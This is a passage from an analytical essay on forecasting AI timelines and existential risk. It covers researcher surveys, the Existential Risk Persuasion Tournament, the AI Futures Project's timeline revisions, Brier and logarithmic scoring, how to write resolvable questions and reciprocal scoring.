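In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) of the AI Futures Project, which published *AI 2027*, forecast when AI will reach the "automated coder" stage. At that stage, the leading AI company would rather dismiss its human programmers than stop using AI to write code. They base the forecast on a measurable input, how much AI speeds up programmers now, and assume that the speed-up minus one doubles at a steady rate.

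Daniel Kokotajlo estimates that the speed-up is now 2, that the speed-up minus one doubles every five months, and that an automated coder corresponds to a speed-up of 20. Growing from 1 to 19 takes about 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, from August 2026 to May 2028.

People disagree about the present speed-up, and the answer depends heavily on it. The table changes only that figure.

| Present speed-up | Source | Automated coder |
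|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | Top of the range in a study by METR, an organisation that tests AI systems | May 2029 |
| 2 | Kokotajlo's estimate | May 2028 |
| 4 | Average answer of staff at the AI company Anthropic | September 2027 |

METR thought its own figures were too low because people who expected AI to help them were less willing to take part. Kokotajlo and his colleagues think Anthropic's staff probably exaggerate. The doubling time might also change. The target of 20 is a guess, and the fuller version of their model uses 32, which would add about four months.

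This partly answers the claim that there is no theory. Anyone who accepts the trend would find it hard to defend a date such as 2060. But the step from a measured speed-up to a company without human programmers is untested, because no company has got there.

### Whether track records can show skill

A forecaster without past cases or a theory can still point to a record of good forecasts. Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that such a record is much evidence of skill at forecasting existential risk. Someone who forecasts elections well has no special authority on whether aliens will land next year, and the results of forecasts about 2100 will come too late to be useful. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022) share part of this doubt. In *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, they write that forecasting tournaments are poorly suited to the subject because feedback on accuracy is slow and it is hard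 to find nearer events that could stand in for the distant ones.

Narayanan and Kapoor also argue that scoring rules hardly penalise people who exaggerate rare risks. They imagine two forecasters who know the true probability of every event, with the probabilities spread evenly between 0 and 100 per cent. One reports them exactly, while the other never reports less than 1 per cent and so exaggerates a one-in-a-million risk ten-thousandfold. If the two answered different sets of questions, each would need to answer about a trillion before the exact forecaster had a 95 per cent chance of getting the better Brier score.

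So many questions are needed mainly because the forecasters answer different ones. If they answered the same questions, they would share the same lucky and unlucky outcomes, and only the questions on which they disagreed would affect the comparison. About 80,000 questions would then be enough. About 800 of these would concern events with a probability below 1 per cent, and those 800 would be enough on their own. A tournament of that size would be very large but feasible. It would show which forecasters overestimate the probability of ordinary rare events, but not whether the same people overestimate the danger from AI.

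They also suspect that published estimates of AI risk are too high for other reasons. People who believe that AI will change the world are more likely to become AI researchers, and people who worry about extinction are more likely to take up forecasting. The logarithmic score, another common scoring rule, gives an unlimited penalty to anyone who says zero and is wrong, so unsure forecasters may lean towards the top of their range. But a fairly high answer can be honest. Someone who thinks a risk is equally likely to be 2 per cent or practically nothing should say 1 per cent, because about 1 per cent of such events would happen.

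### Acting without a probability

Defenders of probabilities also challenge the conclusion, arguing that a government acts as if it had a probability in mind, whether or not it names one. Suppose a safeguard costs £1 billion and would certainly prevent a disaster costing £200 billion. It is worth buying if the chance of the disaster is above 0.5 per cent, so a government that refuses to pay behaves as if the chance were lower. Helmer made the same point about planners who refuse to forecast.

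This is correct, but it does not supply the missing evidence. In the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, the median AI expert gave a 3 per cent chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, and the median superforecaster gave 0.38 per cent. The government would buy the safeguard if it used the expert figure as the chance of the disaster but not if it used the superforecaster figure, so it still has to decide which to believe.

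Narayanan and Kapoor want governments to choose policies that suit a range of risk estimates and do some good even if the risk is negligible. They also write that restricting AI development would probably increase existential risk, and promise to argue for this in a later essay. But that claim is also a judgement about the probability of an unprecedented event, so their objections to other estimates apply to it too.

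Lohn (2026), in *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, accepts that experts' guesses may be the best evidence available, but points out that risk analysts can describe uncertainty without asking for a single probability.

### What AI researchers have predicted since 1972

Researchers have been predicting dates for human-level AI for decades, so there is some record for checking their judgement. In 2012 Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala analysed 95 such predictions. More than a third expected human-level AI 15 to 25 years after the prediction, and experts' predictions looked much like those of non-experts. Japan's forecasts of a way to prevent cancer from spreading followed a similar pattern. This pattern could come from constant optimism, or from a breakthrough that might happen in any year.

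Muehlhauser (2016) examined the common view that people have repeatedly overhyped AI and that forecasters should correct for this. Expecting slower progress for this reason would have made forecasts less accurate on most of the AI benchmarks that forecasters have tried to predict since 2021.

Surveys have given later dates for human-level AI than most individual predictions. Gruetzemacher and two colleagues, who ran their own survey in 2018, list earlier ones going back to 1972, when Donald Michie polled the audience of a lecture series in London. The definitions of human-level AI in the table differ a little.

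| Survey | Who answered | Median date for human-level AI |
|---|---|---|
| 1972 | Audience of a London lecture series | Most said 2022 or later |
| 2012 | 170 people, over 40% from groups interested in AGI | 2040 |
| 2016 | 352 authors of machine-learning papers | 2061 |
| 2022 | AI researchers | 2060 |
| 2023 | 2,778 AI researchers | 2047 |

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2024; journal version 2025) reports the last of these surveys. The median researcher expected an even chance of machines outperforming people at every task by 2047, and of every occupation being fully automated by 2116.

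These two answers are hard to reconcile because jobs consist of tasks, so machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than people can also do every job. A consistent respondent would therefore not expect jobs to be automated later than tasks. In 2016 the answers had been 45 years for tasks and 120 years for jobs. Sarma and colleagues explain that full automation requires companies to deploy the machines as well as build them, but the questionnaire's instructions were to consider whether automation was feasible, not whether anyone would adopt it. Respondents may think of a surgeon or a head teacher when asked about jobs, and of something more like a test when asked about tasks.

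Experts' answers also depend on how the question is framed. In 2016 the organisers asked half the participants when human-level AI would reach given probabilities, and the other half how likely it would be by given years. According to Sarma and colleagues, such differences in framing can shift the estimated date by 10 to 15 years. The median estimate shifted by about as much between 2022 and 2023, after systems such as ChatGPT had surprised many people.

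Forecasts also depend on which experts are surveyed. Gruetzemacher and his colleagues received 164 complete replies from people at three conferences. Attendees of the conference on human-level AI gave earlier dates and narrower ranges than attendees of the two mainstream AI conferences, and the difference was statistically significant for all five forecasts of when AI could do various shares of human work.

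Researchers have done better on specific milestones. Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* checked the 2016 survey's 32 milestones after ChatGPT appeared, and on its broadest summary judged the timing of the researchers' forecasts "just right". Later forecasts about mathematics were far too slow. Todd cites a December 2024 survey in which more than a thousand AI researchers forecast when AI would solve an important open mathematics problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize Problems. Their median date was about 2054, but OpenAI published its agents' computer-checked solution to one of these in September 2026, less than two years after the survey. One early result does not prove the median unreasonable, because a forecaster whose median is 2054 can still give some chance to 2026.

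### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament gave specialists and superforecasters months to think and argue, whereas surveys usually take people's first answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* describes how participants worked from June to October 2022 on questions about AI, nuclear weapons and engineered diseases. They could earn bonuses by writing persuasive arguments and by predicting what other participants would say. The tournament defined a "catastrophe" as the death of at least a tenth of humanity within five years.

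| By 2100 | Median expert | Median superforecaster |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe from any cause | 20% | 9% |
| Human extinction from any cause | 6% | 1% |
| Human extinction from AI | 3% (AI experts) | 0.38% |

Individual forecasts differed even more than the medians. A quarter of the AI experts put the risk of extinction from AI at 12 per cent or more, and a quarter put it at 0.25 per cent or less. Narayanan and Kapoor read the participants' written reasons and found hardly any quantitative models, and mostly the same speculation about superintelligent machines that ordinary people produce.

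Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that the experts and superforecasters did not materially change each other's views in four months of discussion. Some participants blamed the format, in which they debated through written comments and could wait more than a week for a reply. According to comments on the announcement, 51 per cent of the experts dropped out, compared with 19 per cent of the superforecasters. About 42 per cent of the experts had been to an Effective Altruism meetup, compared with 9 per cent of the superforecasters. The experts who stayed may therefore have been more worried about extinction than their colleagues.

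The response format may also have affected the estimates. In a separate survey, members of the public estimated extinction risk to be about a million times lower when asked for odds, such as "1 in 1,000", than when asked for percentages. An employee of the institute thought the effect would be smaller for experts and superforecasters, but the tournament did not test this.

The first results suggest that superforecasters were more surprised by AI than experts were. The Forecasting Research Institute reports the average probability each group had assigned to four outcomes that happened.

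| Outcome | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH, a set of mathematics problems | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score reached on MMLU, a test of general knowledge | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score reached on QuALITY, a reading test | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

If the four outcomes were independent, they would strongly favour the experts. Multiplying each group's probabilities gives 0.2 per cent for the experts and 0.003 per cent for the superforecasters, a ratio of about 65 to 1. But all four resulted from a single surprise, that language models improved quickly. If they are counted as one outcome, the average probabilities of 24.6 per cent for the experts and 9.7 per cent for the superforecasters give a ratio of only about 2.5 to 1.

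On the climate questions, by contrast, both groups overestimated progress. The median expert expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024, and the median superforecaster expected $4.50, but it cost $7.50. Experts expected machines to remove 0.60 million tonnes of carbon dioxide a year from the air, and superforecasters expected 0.32 million, but the actual figure was 0.01 million.

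Experts in AI and in climate technology both expected faster progress in their fields than superforecasters did. This made the experts more accurate than the superforecasters on AI but less accurate on climate technology, so the AI experts' better forecasts may come more from enthusiasm for their subject than from knowledge of it. Across all 38 resolved questions, experts and superforecasters were about equally accurate, and both did much better than a sample of the educated public.

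One of the next tests comes in 2030, when the organisers will check whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom says that AGI exists. Superforecasters put the chance at 1 per cent and experts at 9 per cent.

### AI forecasts scored since 2021

Forecasters had underestimated AI before the tournament. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) describes a contest that the machine-learning professor Jacob Steinhardt ran in 2021, in which professional forecasters predicted scores on MATH and MMLU a year ahead. They expected the best model to score about 13 per cent on MATH, but it scored about 50. In a second contest, for 2023, forecasters' predictions were again too low, and AI experts' predictions were lower still. In the tournament, however, the experts did better on AI, so it is unclear which group judges AI progress better.

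Todd scored a wider range of forecasts in October 2026 and found that almost everyone had underestimated progress over the previous eighteen months. Superforecasters and the public were the least accurate, and AI experts did somewhat better. The main exception was the heads of AI companies, who were slightly too optimistic. Todd suggests that reading their "six months" as "six to eighteen months" would have worked well.

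| Measure | Forecast for the end of 2026 | Result |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | 32% (Todd, higher than most) | 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | 23% (Todd, well above average) | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Length of software task that AI completes 80% of the time | 3 hours (most forecasters) | Reached in April 2026 |
| Combined yearly revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic, at the current rate | $90 billion (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |

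Todd gives two reasons for forecasting too low. Progress had sped up in 2024, and Todd placed many forecasts halfway between the new pace and the old one, but the new pace continued. Todd had also treated each percentage point as equally hard to gain. Raising a test score from 2 to 4 per cent is about as much progress as raising it from 10 to 20, because the odds of a correct answer roughly double in both cases.

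Extending the trend in odds would have helped, but forecasters would still have had to choose where the trend began. Epoch AI gives the best FrontierMath score as 2 per cent before OpenAI announced its o3 model in December 2024, 24 per cent just afterwards, and 40.7 per cent at the end of 2025. A forecaster who expected the odds to grow in 2026 by the same factor as they had from the starting score to the end of 2025 would have predicted 96 per cent by the end of 2026 if they started from 2 per cent, and 60 per cent if they started from 24 per cent.

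Forecasts made one year ahead were better. Epoch AI reports that in a survey about 2025, the median forecast for FrontierMath was 40 per cent, which was almost exactly right. The median for OSWorld, which tests simple computer use, was 60 per cent, and the actual score was 72.6. For Cybench, a test of hacking skill, the median was 20 points too low. Metaculus reports that its own AI forecasts beat simple baselines. It rejects the claim that their Brier score of 0.207 on yes-or-no questions is "near chance", since always answering 50 per cent would give a worse score of 0.25. A perfectly calibrated forecaster who always said 71 per cent would score about 0.206, so 0.207 indicates some skill, but not a great deal.

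Todd's selection of forecasts is informal, and the most striking misses concern benchmarks and revenue, not jobs or economic output.

### Dates that moved later and then earlier

Kokotajlo and his colleague Eli Lifland have published their changing estimates of when AI will match top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. The AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* gives their median dates up to January 2026. In April, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) moved those dates about a year and a half earlier.

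| Forecast made | Kokotajlo's median | Lifland's median |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 2029 | 2060 |
| 2022 | 2027 (December) | 2050 (July) |
| April 2025 | 2028 | 2031 |
| January 2026 | End of 2030 | Start of 2035 |
| April 2026 | About mid-2029 | About mid-2033 |

Lifland and Kokotajlo both moved their dates later during 2025, partly because their newer model gave later dates and progress seemed slower than in the *AI 2027* scenario. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (February 2026), they found that measurable progress had been about 65 per cent as fast as in the scenario. They raised the figure to about 75 per cent with later data, and revised it to between 70 and 90 per cent in August.

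In November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues changed their dates much more sharply. METR had estimated that Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, and guessed that AI itself accounted for about four fifths of the acceleration. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (2026), Lifland, Halstead and colleagues concluded that AI was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. Unless developers deliberately slow down, they all now expect a "superhuman AI researcher" to arrive in 2027, meaning that a company would rather rely on AI alone than employ the world's best human researchers without AI. They give a 35 to 65 per cent chance that AI will outperform top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

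Less than three months earlier, even their most aggressive forecast had put the chance of this speed-up by November below 4 per cent. Either their model was badly wrong or METR's estimate is too high. METR said that any figure from 1.3 to 3 would not surprise it, and if the true figure is 1.3, AI would account for a speed-up of only about 1.2. The new dates therefore depend heavily on one uncertain measurement from one company.

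In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Zvi Mowshowitz agrees that the dates should move earlier but puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 slightly below 50 per cent. Mowshowitz argues that forecasters should have made many of these changes months before METR reported, because OpenAI and Anthropic were already describing how fast their own work was going.

### Errors in the same direction

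Most of the large errors in AI forecasts since 2021 were in the same direction, but they were not all independent. Benchmark scores tend to rise together, so the four errors in Todd's comparison are closer to one large error than to four separate ones.

The direction of experts' errors also depends on the subject and the period. RAND's 1964 panel expected intelligent machines decades too early, and the tournament's participants expected too much from climate technology. A ministry that corrected every technology forecast on the assumption that experts underestimate progress would have overspent on hydrogen.

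Repeated errors in one direction count against forecasters more than scattered errors do, because anyone who can tell which way their next revision will go should make it now. Forecasters in Steinhardt's contest learned in 2022 that they had underestimated AI, yet many of them did so again the following year. Most members of the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel also underestimated it in 2025. These forecasters had quick feedback, one of Kahneman and Klein's conditions for expert intuition, but the pace of progress changed before they had learned enough from it. Todd reports correcting both mistakes by the end of 2025 and forecasting more accurately since then, so individuals can probably learn to forecast a year or so ahead.

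Narayanan and Kapoor suspect that enthusiasm inflates estimates, and they would trust superforecasters over AI experts. But in Todd's comparison, superforecasters were among the worst at predicting AI's abilities, and company heads, who have the strongest reasons to exaggerate, were among the best. Company heads also know about models they have not released. The comparison does not test their estimates of the danger, since someone can be right about how fast AI improves and wrong about how much harm it will do.

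The choice of question seems to have mattered more than the elaborate parts of the forecasting methods. Months of debate with money at stake barely changed the tournament's estimates of risk, but asking about jobs instead of tasks moved the survey's forecast dates by 69 years. Better debates or larger panels would not remove that difference.

Moving every AI date earlier to correct for the latest error is risky. Kokotajlo and Lifland moved their dates later in 2025 as evidence of slower progress came in, and had to reverse the change within a year. Wider ranges would protect against errors in both directions, and most people's ranges are too narrow. Carlini (2025), in *Forecasting AI 2025 update*, asked readers for ranges they were 90 per cent sure would contain the right answer. On a question about programming contests, the ranges were so narrow and far apart that no possible answer could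 fall inside more than half of them.

In August 2026 the middle 80 per cent of Kokotajlo's forecast for an automated coder ran from January 2027 to April 2030, while Lifland's ran from June 2027 to October 2070. A ministry could not schedule anything using a 43-year range, but it would have known that it needed plans for both 2027 and 2050.

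## Recording forecasts so that they can be scored later

Kokotajlo and Lifland published a date and a range each time they changed their minds, so anyone can see how much their forecasts changed. Earlier technology forecasters seldom left as much to check. When Muehlhauser looked in 2019 for a track record of forecasts ten or more years ahead, he concluded that he could learn little from past exercises.

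1. Many forecasts were too vague to judge. In 1964, for example, forecasters expected "sophisticated, high-IQ machines" by 2000, which might or might not include a chess computer.
2. Some precise forecasts were hard to check. A forecaster in 1967 expected about 232 million Americans aged 14 and over in 2000, but the two sources that the checkers found disagreed, and one of them counted from age 15.
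3. Forecasters rarely gave probabilities. If half of someone's forecasts come true, that is a good result for forecasts made at 50 per cent and a poor one for forecasts made at 90.
4. There was usually no simple method to compare them with, so nobody could tell whether the forecasts had been hard or easy.
5. Forecasters had little reason to aim for accuracy. As far as Muehlhauser could tell, nobody who ran or paid for the best-known studies had gone back to check them.
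6. Researchers had rarely designed studies that could show why some forecasts beat others, for example by assigning methods at random.
7. The lessons might not apply to his own employer, a grant-maker whose staff write forecasts quickly and often about things that are hard to define.

Japan is an exception to the lack of checking, since judges there have reviewed the national surveys several times. Most of the other problems are easy to avoid when the forecast is made but almost impossible to fix afterwards; for example, it is too late to ask the 1964 panellists how sure they were.

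### Turning a vague forecast into a question

One of Muehlhauser's vague examples is the 1964 forecast that reliable weather forecasts would be in use between 1972 and 1988. An optimist could have claimed success in 1964 for next-day forecasts in a desert, and a pessimist could still deny it today because nobody can forecast rain a month ahead. Gordon and Helmer could have asked this instead:

> Will the US Weather Bureau, or its successor, forecast Chicago's maximum temperature three days ahead to within 3 degrees Fahrenheit on at least 300 days of any one calendar year from 1965 to 1988?

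Anyone with the figures could answer this question without having to interpret its wording. The clause about a successor would have mattered, because the Weather Bureau became the National Weather Service in 1970. The organisers would also have had to specify which thermometer to use, because Chicago's official readings moved from one airport to another in 1980.

The new question covers only part of what people want from a weather forecast, so the organisers would need other questions about rain and storms. They would also have to justify the numbers they chose, because a year with 299 good forecasts counts as a failure even though no user would notice the difference between 299 and 300.

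Writing such a question is harder when nobody has measured anything like the event before. In *Conditional Trees*, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) wrote one about AI systems taking control of people's lives out of human hands. It resolves as yes if AI systems in any country do one of several things by 2030, such as freezing assets affecting at least 1 per cent of the population for more than a year, or keeping at least 5 per cent of voting-age citizens from taking part in a national election. People who dispute these thresholds will probably still agree on whether an event has crossed them.

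### What to write down

The table shows a full record for the weather question, with invented entries.

| Part of the record | Entry |
|---|---|
| Resolution criteria | The question above. A year with more than ten missing days does not count |
| Source for the outcome | The bureau's published forecasts and its readings at the official Chicago station |
| Final date | 31 December 1988 |
| Probability | 70 per cent, stated on 1 June 1964 |
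| Reasons | Faster computers and weather satellites, both expected by 1970 |
| Baseline | 0 per cent if accuracy stays as it is, 40 per cent if it improves as fast as in the past decade |
| Checker | A university statistics department, paid from money set aside in 1964 |
| Storage | Printed copies in two national libraries |

If a forecast gives a probability for only one date, organisers have to wait until that date to score it. Tetlock and colleagues recommend asking whether the event will ever happen and, if so, by what dates it will be 25, 50, 75 and 99 per cent likely to have happened. The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel asked about AGI in a similar form. Its median answers were an 80 per cent chance of AGI by 2100 and, if it happens, a 25 per cent chance before 2039 and a 50 per cent chance before 2050. An expert who gave exactly those answers would be giving AGI a 20 per cent chance by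 2039 and a 40 per cent chance by 2050. Organisers could score the 2039 forecast eleven years before the 2050 one.

Written reasons matter because two forecasters can give the same probability for opposite reasons. Tetlock and colleagues imagine a forecaster in 1997 who gives North Korea's regime a 20 per cent chance of surviving ten years and, if it survives, a 90 per cent chance of having the bomb. Another forecaster reverses the two figures. Both put the chance that the regime survives and has the bomb at 18 per cent, so they would get the same score when North Korea tested a bomb in 2006. Only their written reasons would show that the first understood the weapons programme and the second understood the regime.

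Researchers have also begun to score forecasters' explanations. In *Measuring Judgment Quality in Natural-Language Explanations* (2026), a language model reads the question, the possible answers, the resolution criteria, the dated forecast and the forecaster's explanation, then scores the explanation from 0 to 2 on each of 60 patterns, such as persistence with a difficult task. These scores are available long before the outcome is known, but they are useful for long-range questions only if forecasters with high scores are also more accurate at that range.

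The baseline for scoring forecasts should be recorded before the outcome is known. Tetlock and colleagues compared their forecasters with a hypothetical forecaster who knew what share of countries would change, which nobody could have known at the time. A forecast of no change, a simple trend, and a poll of educated people taken in the same month as the forecasts would all have been fairer comparisons.

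A forecasting project should name who will check its forecasts and fund the work. Tetlock and colleagues say they might never have written up their 25-year results without Muehlhauser's prodding. Sarma and colleagues want forecasting institutions to be independent of the organisations whose futures they predict, which would rule out an AI company as the judge of its own forecasts. The checker doesn't need to settle every question, because honesty remains the best strategy as long as each answer has some chance of being checked, as Lehmann (2024) notes in *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth*. A government with a thousand forecasts on file could therefore announce that it will thoroughly investigate a hundred of them, chosen at random.

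Records also have to outlast the people who made them. Tetlock's question about nuclear war runs to 2097, and Metaculus hosts a series of AI questions that opened in August 2024 and is due to close in July 2100. McCaslin and colleagues put an archived copy beside every web link in their report. The same precaution is sensible for any document cited in the resolution criteria, since a dead link makes a question as hard to settle as vague wording does.

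### The Brier and logarithmic scores

For a yes-or-no question, the Brier score is (*f* − *x*)², where *f* is the stated probability and *x* is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. The logarithmic score is −ln(*f*) if the event happens and −ln(1 − *f*) if it does not. Lower scores are better. A forecaster who says 90 per cent gets a Brier score of 0.01 and a logarithmic score of 0.11 if the event happens, and 0.81 and 2.30 if it does not.

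Both are proper scoring rules, which means that forecasters expect their best score when they state what they believe. If the true chance is *p* and the forecast is *f*, the expected Brier score is *p*(1 − *f*)² + (1 − *p*)*f*², which simplifies to (*f* − *p*)² + *p*(1 − *p*). The forecaster controls only the first term, which is smallest when *f* equals *p*. Without the squares, the rule would reward false certainty. Someone who thinks the chance is 20 per cent would expect a score of 0.32 for saying so and a better score of 0.20 for saying zero.

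The Brier and logarithmic scores differ most when a disaster happens that forecasters thought almost impossible. Suppose one person gave it a 1 per cent chance and another gave it 0.01 per cent. Their Brier scores are nearly the same, at 0.98 and 1.00, but their logarithmic scores are 4.6 and 9.2. Tetlock and colleagues therefore prefer the logarithmic score for catastrophes, where dismissing a real danger is the worst mistake. However, it gives an infinite penalty to anyone who said zero if the event happens. They avoided this by treating every answer of 0 per cent as 1 per cent and every answer of 100 per cent as 99 per cent.

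An average Brier score mixes calibration with discrimination. To separate them, the checker groups the questions by the probability that the forecaster gave and finds what share of each group happened. The average score then splits into three parts:

Brier score = calibration error + uncertainty − discrimination

Each group contains the forecasts that gave the same probability. Calibration error is the average squared gap between each group's stated probability and the share of its events that happened. Discrimination is the average squared gap between that share and *b*, the share of all the events that happened. Uncertainty is *b*(1 − *b*), which depends only on the questions.

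Suppose four people forecast the same 100 events, 40 of which happen. Three of the forecasters sort the events into the same two groups of 50. Five events happen in one group and 35 in the other.

| Forecaster's answers | Calibration error | Uncertainty | Discrimination | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40% to everything | 0 | 0.24 | 0 | 0.24 |
| 10% and 70% | 0 | 0.24 | 0.09 | 0.15 |
| 10% and 90% | 0.02 | 0.24 | 0.09 | 0.17 |
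| 90% and 10% | 0.50 | 0.24 | 0.09 | 0.65 |

A forecaster who always says 40 per cent is perfectly calibrated if 40 per cent of the events happen, but does not distinguish between questions. One who says 10 per cent for the less likely events and 90 per cent for the more likely ones, when the actual frequencies are less extreme, is overconfident but far more useful. One who swaps those two forecasts sorts the questions just as well but labels the groups the wrong way round, so this measure of discrimination means little unless the calibration error is small.

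Scoring calibration and discrimination separately shows that Tetlock's proliferation experts outperformed non-experts mainly in discrimination. The experts scored 0.046 on discrimination and the non-experts 0.023, while their calibration errors were nearly the same, at 0.002 and 0.003.

People scored on their average may also be tempted to avoid hard questions. According to *Alignment Problems With Current Forecasting Platforms* (2021), someone with an average Brier score of 0.16 should skip every question with a true chance between 20 and 80 per cent, even if they know that chance exactly, because answering would be expected to worsen their average. Organisers can prevent this by making everyone answer the same questions, or by scoring each answer against the baseline for that question.

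### How little one event shows

Suppose an event has a true chance of 20 per cent, and one forecaster says 20 and another says 10. If the event happens, their Brier scores are 0.64 and 0.81, so the better forecaster wins by 0.17. If it does not happen, their scores are 0.04 and 0.01, and the better forecaster loses by 0.03. On a single question, the better forecaster therefore loses 80 per cent of the time, although their score is better by 0.01 on average (0.2 × 0.17 − 0.8 × 0.03).

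The standard deviation of the gap on one question is 0.08, eight times the expected gap. Over *n* independent questions of this kind, the standard error of the average gap is 0.08 divided by the square root of *n*. It falls to 0.005, half the expected gap, when *n* is 256. After 256 questions, the worse forecaster would still be ahead about 2 per cent of the time, and the observed gap would be less than twice its standard error about half the time. An organiser who wants an 80 per cent chance of observing a gap at least twice its standard error needs about 500 questions.

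If a forecaster's error is *d*, the expected gap reaches twice its standard error after 16*p*(1 − *p*)/*d*² questions. When the true probability is 20 per cent, that means 29 questions for a forecaster who says 50 per cent and 1,024 for one who says 15 per cent. Organisers can therefore identify very inaccurate forecasters fairly soon, but they may never find out which of two good forecasters is better.

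Long-range forecasters seldom have hundreds of independent questions. Tetlock's proliferation results are based on three countries, and scores on AI benchmarks tend to rise together. Tetlock and colleagues call this the problem of a single run of history. Nobody will know whether the yearly risk of nuclear war between 1997 and 2022 was 5 per cent, and the world was lucky, or a billion times smaller. Tetlock and colleagues suggest practising on simulations of battlefields or financial markets, where organisers can run the same situation thousands of times and know the true probabilities. That would show who reasons well about the simulated world, which may not resemble the real one.

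### Nearer milestones

Asking about earlier events that bear on the distant one shortens the wait for a score. In their 1995 AI textbook, Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig plotted the ratings of chess programs since 1965 and extended the line. As *Forecasting AI Progress* describes, they correctly expected a program to overtake the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997.

A milestone helps only if its result would change people's minds about the final question. Suppose someone gives a catastrophe a 10 per cent chance and an earlier warning event a 20 per cent chance. They will raise their forecast of the catastrophe to 30 per cent if the warning event happens and lower it to 5 per cent if it doesn't. The expected squared change in their forecast, using squared differences as the Brier score does, is 0.2 × 0.20² + 0.8 × 0.05², or 0.01. Learning for certain whether the catastrophe will happen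 would give 0.09, so by this measure the milestone is about a ninth as informative as the full answer.

McCaslin and colleagues used a measure of this kind to look for good milestones for forecasting extinction from AI by 2100. Between May 2022 and October 2023, they asked 21 experts and three superforecasters which events would most change their estimates. They turned the answers into 75 questions, and eight superforecasters then estimated how likely each event was and how much it would change their estimates of extinction. For comparison, the researchers used the ten AI questions with the most forecasters on two public platforms.

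Nine of the 13 interview questions in that comparison were more informative than any of the ten platform questions. Among questions due by 2030, the interview questions were on average nine times as informative as the platform questions. The most informative platform question, on whether researchers would succeed in aligning very advanced AI, was 0.28 per cent as informative as the full answer. The most informative interview question for 2030, the one about frozen assets and lost votes, was 3.55 per cent as informative.

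Choosing questions this way clearly beats choosing popular ones, though there were only eight raters and the interviews took a lot of work. But 3.55 per cent is still so little that a superforecaster who learned the answer in 2030 would remain almost as unsure about 2100 as before. The figures also rest on people's predictions of how they would change their minds, which nobody can check until the questions come due. In the 2022 tournament, forecasters' accuracy on the questions that had come due by 2025 had almost no relation to their views about 2100.

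### Conditional questions

Governments usually want to know what a policy would change. *Reciprocal Scoring* (Karger, Monrad and colleagues, 2021) uses mask mandates in the Covid-19 pandemic to explain why the natural approach, comparing a forecast with the policy to one without it, can mislead.

Suppose a severe wave and a mild one are equally likely. A mask mandate cuts deaths by a tenth in either case, from 400,000 to 360,000 in a severe wave and from 100,000 to 90,000 in a mild one. The government is 80 per cent likely to impose a mandate in a severe wave and 20 per cent likely in a mild one. A forecaster who knows all this should expect 306,000 deaths if there is a mandate and 160,000 if there is not, because a mandate is a sign that the wave is severe. A minister who compared these forecasts would wrongly conclude that the mandate nearly doubles deaths.

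The remedy is to ask what would happen if the government imposed the policy immediately, with everything else as it is, so that forecasters don't have to guess why it acted. But these answers are as hard to score as the Metaculus workshop's paired forecasts, since nobody will see what would have happened otherwise.

### Scoring people on each other's forecasts

Karger and colleagues designed reciprocal scoring for questions that nobody can settle for decades, if ever. The organisers divide good forecasters into two separate teams and ask each person to predict the other team's median forecast. The closer the prediction, the larger the prize. If forecasters believe that the other team is competent and trying hard, their best guess at its median is their own best estimate of the truth.

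In June 2021 they tested the method on 1,284 people recruited online, who answered ten questions about the end of that month, on subjects such as oil prices, the weather and Covid-19 cases. They randomly assigned people to compete for prizes based on the real outcomes, to compete for prizes based on closeness to a panel of superforecasters, or to join a control group whose prizes were drawn by lot. The table gives each group's median error relative to the control group's average, in units of the control group's standard deviation, so more negative figures are better.

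| Basis of the prizes | Error of the central forecast | Error across the whole range |
|---|---|---|
| Real outcomes | −0.53 | −0.61 |
| Closeness to superforecasters | −0.52 | −0.51 |
| Lottery | −0.34 | −0.32 |

Reciprocal scoring did as well as ordinary scoring on the central forecasts and slightly worse on the full ranges, and both clearly beat the lottery. This is good evidence that the method makes people try harder. But the questions were about events less than four weeks away, so the experiment could not show whether the method works when the other team knows little more than the person predicting its forecasts.

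Lehmann notes that the test also differed from the method as described, because participants predicted the forecasts of superforecasters, whom they had reason to think better than themselves, while in a real tournament they would be predicting those of their equals. After reviewing more than 25 methods for rewarding answers that nobody can check, Lehmann found the evidence thin and advised against using any of them yet. In a 2014 experiment on a related method by Gao and colleagues, players soon learned to coordinate on false answers that paid better, and people on a flat fee were more truthful, though that game was unusually easy to cheat at. Atanasov and colleagues got a more favourable result when they scored people against the group's combined forecast on unlikely events, which improved accuracy about as much as scoring them against the outcomes.

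Karger and colleagues discuss four ways in which people could defeat the method: predicting a bias they expect in the other team, withholding something the other team does not know, putting in little effort, and colluding. They suggest large teams as protection against withholding. If each of 50 people on the other team has a 10 per cent chance of finding an obscure article, the chance that all of them miss it is 0.5 per cent. This calculation assumes independent searches, but people who read the same newspapers do not search independently.

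Reciprocal scoring has more trouble with a mistake that all the forecasters share. For example, a member of the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel who had foreseen how fast AI would improve at mathematics would have scored higher under this method by hiding that forecast. Reciprocal scoring therefore suits questions that good forecasters can answer if they make the effort, but is much less suitable for a technology without precedents.

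### Bets between rival schools

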